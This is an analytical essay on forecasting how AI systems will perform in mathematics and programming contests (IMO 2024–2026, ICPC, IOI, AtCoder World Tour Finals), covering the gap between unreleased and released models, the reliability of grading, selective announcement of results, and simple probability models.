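Kramnik had a copy of Deep Fritz for eight weeks before he played it. When an AI company enters a human contest in mathematics or programming, outsiders usually cannot try its entry, because the company enters an unreleased model instead of the one it sells to the public. The public record then consists of people's results with the released model and the company's announcements about earlier contests. The unknown improvement is how much better the competing model is than the released one.

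### One point short of gold in 2024

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to write proofs for six problems worth seven points each. About 8% of them win gold.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the Olympiad's six problems in July 2024 and scored 28 points. According to the news site The Decoder, 58 of the 609 contestants reached the gold threshold of 29 points. The systems would have reached it with one point of partial credit on either unsolved problem.

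However, the systems did not work under the students' conditions. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that experts first translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems then needed two to three days of computation.

A forecaster could still use the result as a starting point for 2025. If a system gets either full marks or nothing on each problem, any gold threshold from 29 to 35 points requires five solutions. Suppose the problems are equally hard, and the forecaster begins with a uniform prior for p, the chance of solving one. After four solutions in six attempts, the density for p is 105p⁴(1 − p)², and the chance of solving at least five next time is:

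∫₀¹ 105p⁴(1 − p)² · [6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶] dp ≈ 34%

That forecast is for an unchanged system that again has days to work. Its chance would be lower under the students' time limit, so a forecast well above 34% under that limit could only be justified by expected improvement or by another company's entry.

### Released and unreleased models in 2025

MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competition problems, ran the leading public models on the 2025 IMO. Marcus reports in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that none of them scored high enough for a bronze medal. About half the contestants win a medal, so the best public model scored in the lower half.

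Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points on the same paper. Both solved the first five problems and scored zero on the sixth, which only six of the 630 students solved in full. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) reports that Google's model worked within the time limit this time. In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that its model worked from the official problem statements in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet.

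The IMO's own graders marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark each of its proofs independently. The gold threshold that year was 35 points, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), so OpenAI's model would have missed gold if a stricter grader had deducted a single point. Google's official result makes OpenAI's claim more believable, since a similar model solved the same five problems, but it does not show that OpenAI's proofs were correct.

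The difference between no medal and gold also overstates how much better the unreleased models were. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, solved five of the six problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model that had done best in MathArena's test. They built a pipeline around the model, a fixed series of steps for producing and checking solutions. They worked after the contest and could have adjusted the pipeline to these problems, so their result is weaker evidence than a score on problems they had never seen. But it suggests that much of the gap came from how people ran the model.

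Even the number of attempts can make a large difference. MathArena's figures came from a best-of-4 setting, in which the model produces four answers and submits the one that looks best. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in four attempts 76% of the time, but its success rate rises from 30% to 76% only if it can recognise the correct answer. A forecaster who looks only at the model's name will miss a change in the pipeline or the number of attempts.

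The two companies' entries also differed in how far ahead of their public models they were. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said the public would have to wait "many months" for a model as good as OpenAI's entry. A senior researcher at Google DeepMind described its entry as "very close to the main Gemini model", according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

The 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, held two months later, allowed a more direct comparison because OpenAI used both GPT-5, which it had already released, and an experimental model. Willison (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and the experimental model solved the last and hardest. The experimental model needed nine submissions for that problem, which no human team solved. The gap between the two models was therefore at least one very hard problem. It could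 have been much larger, because a perfect score doesn't put an upper limit on a model's strength, just as AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui didn't put one on AlphaGo's.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, had a question on whether an AI would perform well enough for gold before 2026 at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the IMO's programming counterpart. An undated copy of *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* from before the market resolved shows a probability of 84%. The rules allowed unlimited computing power but only as much time as the human contestants had, so an entry that took three days, as DeepMind's had at the 2024 IMO, would not have counted.

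OpenAI's system finished in the 49th percentile at the 2024 IOI, just short of bronze. An unchanged version would have had almost no chance of reaching the top 30 or so, which the market required for gold. If traders set the 84% before the 2025 contest, nearly all of it came from expected improvement or the chance that another company would succeed. In 2025, OpenAI's system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The market resolved to yes, which gives the 84% a Brier score of 0.03, but if traders had already seen that result, the score is a poor measure of their forecasting.

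Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* recounts an early mathematics forecast that its author made without giving a number. In March 2025, public models at first did badly on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the American national contest. The author wrote at the time that models such as OpenAI's o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve many of these problems, and that minor improvements could probably get them there. By May, Google's Deep Think had solved one of the harder problems the author had singled out.

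A forecast in words has no Brier score, but someone who agreed with Epoch's author and gave an AI a 70% chance of IMO gold would have scored 0.09, while someone who took the March results at face value and gave 10% would have scored 0.81. Both could have seen the same results, but the more accurate forecaster would have looked at how close the failed attempts came. Similarly, readers learned more from professionals' reviews of AlphaGo's moves than from its score against Fan.

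### Full marks in 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (which runs the social network RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42 for their AI models within days of the 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

The organisers gave the companies the problems after the students had finished, and set a deadline for the answers. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited all human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that people could not give hints, edit answers or choose among several solutions, and that the companies did not disclose enough for outsiders to compare their models' size, computing power or number of attempts.

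Huawei's announcement, which appears in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the company's score. Other scores come from people who tested models themselves. The table separates the two kinds.

| System | Points out of 42 | Who produced the score |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers |
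| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math | 42 each | Deedy Das, an investor |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 42 | Deedy Das |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | Cline, a software company |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 41 | Cline |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 35 | Cline |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline |

Kimi K3 has two scores, seven points apart. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, it lost three points on the second problem and four on the sixth. Das's graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude, according to Jurnalul. Kimi K3 may have written better proofs for Das, or his graders may have been more lenient. An unofficial score can be off by several points, which matters most near the threshold. Gold required 29 points in 2026, so DeepSeek V4 Flash would have missed it if a stricter grader had deducted two points.

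Even the official scores do not describe models that the public can use. Xiaohongshu competed with a beta version of its model and promised to release the model openly, according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. But the version that earned the 42 points was not the one Xiaohongshu later published, according to DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026). It was a branch of the model inside a system that wrote proofs, used tools to evaluate them and improved them. Huawei also entered a system built for competitions rather than a general model, according to 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*. It could use outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures.

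The rise from 35 points to 42 therefore reflects both better models and the use of tools, which the two 2025 entries did not have. Cline's results suggest that the models themselves had improved a great deal, since several public models reached a gold-level score a year after none had reached bronze. They also show that the contest is becoming less useful for comparing the best models, because it cannot distinguish between models that both get perfect scores.

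### AtCoder's world finals

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo are more like the matches in earlier sections because the AI competes live against some of the world's best programmers. In the heuristic division, contestants spend the whole contest on one problem that is too hard to solve exactly in practice, such as planning efficient routes, and whoever finds the best answer wins. In the algorithm division, they solve several problems with exact answers.

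OpenAI entered the 2025 heuristic final, which it also sponsored. Its model worked by itself for ten hours and led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. His final score was about 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The model came second, ahead of the other 11 finalists. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, OpenAI did not reveal which model it had used. Outsiders therefore could not test it, even after the contest.

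Before that final, the public record came mostly from another developer. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had entered an agent in an ordinary AtCoder contest in May 2025, and the agent finished 21st among more than 1,000 people, according to the company's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That was a strong result, but hardly anyone would have predicted from it that an AI would come within 10% of winning the world final two months later.

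To win the final, an AI has to beat all 12 human finalists. Jones's game of chance, in which the player who draws the highest random number wins, is a simple model of this. If each person draws one number, the AI has to draw 12 to have an even chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 430 rating points over each person. An AI only as good as each finalist would win one time in 13.

The same model gives a rough forecast for 2026. Suppose OpenAI's entry would have won the 2025 final half the time, since it led for so long and lost narrowly. The table applies the Elo formula to those odds, assuming the human finalists stay as strong as they were in 2025.

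| Chance of winning in 2025 | No improvement | 200-point gain | 400-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 61% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 91% |

The public record also improved between the two finals. Sakana AI reports that its agent, which had placed 21st in an earlier contest, won a later AtCoder contest against 804 people, using several companies' models and about $1,300 of computing. The field was weaker than in a world final, but the result showed that an outside team could now win a contest with other companies' models. OpenAI could combine a similar method with a model nobody else had.

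The finalists published their aims but gave no probabilities. In AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), the Georgian programmer nikaj said his aim was "Not letting AI win". Another finalist, yosupo, said he had added ChatGPT Pro to the list of programmers he respected. AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who beat OpenAI's agent and finished first.

Nobody won it, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they thought would suit humans. The contest ran over two days, with a break in submissions overnight. Psyho told Understanding AI that OpenAI's entry "completely demolished" the human finalists, and guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score (*An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). A forecaster who had expected a 200-point gain from an even starting point would have given the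 AI a 76% chance of winning, for a Brier score of 0.06, though the size of the win suggests that the gain was much larger.

OpenAI also won the algorithm division, where its models had not been good enough to compete a year earlier. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. A model from that time that solved only the two easiest would have scored 1,800 points and lost by a wide margin.

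Minaiev had expected the system to solve everything, and it did, but with much more difficulty than he expected. In OpenAI's private tests on past contests, it had typically finished in under an hour. In Tokyo, it took about three hours to solve the fourth problem and even longer for the fifth. Both were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, so OpenAI had tested the right version but on problems that were too easy.

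The model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. A forecaster who knew only about public models would therefore have been behind only briefly, whereas after the 2025 IMO the public waited many months for a comparable model.

### Thresholds and new problems

A medal threshold doesn't adapt to the AI as an opponent in a match can. Lee Sedol could change his play after losing to AlphaGo, but students in the IMO don't see the AI's answers and can't respond to them. The threshold does move a little from year to year, depending on how hard the problems are and how well the students do. A medal also doesn't require the AI to beat the best human. In 2025, both models reached gold even though five students scored 42, seven points more than either AI.

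A contest like this largely removes the uncertainty about the human's form on match day, but it adds uncertainty about the problems. A forecaster can treat each problem as an opponent with an Elo rating, but can't look up that rating in advance, as they could Lee's, because nobody outside the organising committee sees the IMO problems before the contest.

This makes an old score a weaker guide than it seems. With a uniform prior, a system that solved five of six equally hard problems has a 27% chance of solving all six the next year if it doesn't improve. An unchanged system's real chance in 2026 may have been lower, because the sixth problem is usually the hardest and both 2025 entries scored zero on it. Practice on past papers gives a better estimate of a system's general strength but, as Minaiev found, doesn't predict how hard the next paper will be.

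### Results that companies choose to announce

DeepMind could not have hidden a defeat by Lee, because millions of people were watching, but a company that tests a model privately on an IMO paper can say nothing if the score is disappointing. The IMO described companies as having "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the 2025 problems.

OpenAI announced its gold on a Saturday. Google waited until the following Monday. According to Willison, in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Hassabis said Google had waited for the IMO's board and for official certification. The delay made Google's score more reliable, but official grading does not by itself reveal failures. To reveal those, the organisers would have to publish every entrant's score, or the companies would have to promise in advance to publish their own.

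Suppose two companies announce gold and a forecaster wants to know how likely a typical AI company is to win it next time. With a uniform prior, the answer is 75% if only those two took part, but 30% if six others also took part, failed and kept quiet. The forecaster can't tell from the announcements alone which of these happened.

Hidden failures matter much less when the question is whether any company will announce gold. If eight companies each had an independent 30% chance of gold, there would be a 94% chance that at least one succeeded. Selective announcement can therefore make the typical company look much better than it is without misleading anyone about the best one. A forecaster should check whether the question is about the typical company or the best one.

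AtCoder leaves less room for selection because it named OpenAI as a participant in both 2026 finals and the public could follow the scores. OpenAI still chose which divisions to enter. Its decision to enter the algorithm division after staying out in 2025 was some evidence that its private tests had gone well, just as DeepMind's decision to challenge Lee had been some evidence that DeepMind's own tests had gone well.

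### The best of many hidden versions

Before AlphaGo played Lee, outsiders had to estimate how much one system had improved. But a question such as "Will an AI get full marks at the IMO?" depends on the best result from any company that tries, which may be a company with no record. Xiaohongshu entered the IMO for the first time in 2026, so someone who followed only OpenAI and Google would have missed it.

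If each company has a 27% chance of a perfect score and their results are independent, three companies have a 61% chance of at least one, and six have an 85% chance. But all of them take the same paper, and every system may fail to solve a very hard problem. Suppose half of all papers are easier, giving each company a 50% chance, and half are harder, giving each a 4% chance. The average is still 27%, but the chance of at least one perfect score falls to 50% with three companies and 60% with six.

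Similar training makes the results even less independent. In 2025, OpenAI and Google solved the same five of the six Olympiad problems. A third company with similar methods would have raised the chance of solving the sixth by less than one with a different approach.

One company may also have several unreleased versions and enter the best. DeepMind, for example, was already developing the much stronger AlphaGo Zero when it showed the public other versions. If five versions have strengths that vary with a standard deviation of 100 rating points, the best of them is on average 116 points above their mean. But the company has to pick the best using an internal test. If the test's errors also have a standard deviation of 100 points, the version it picks will on average be only about 80 points above the mean, because the highest test score will be partly due to luck.
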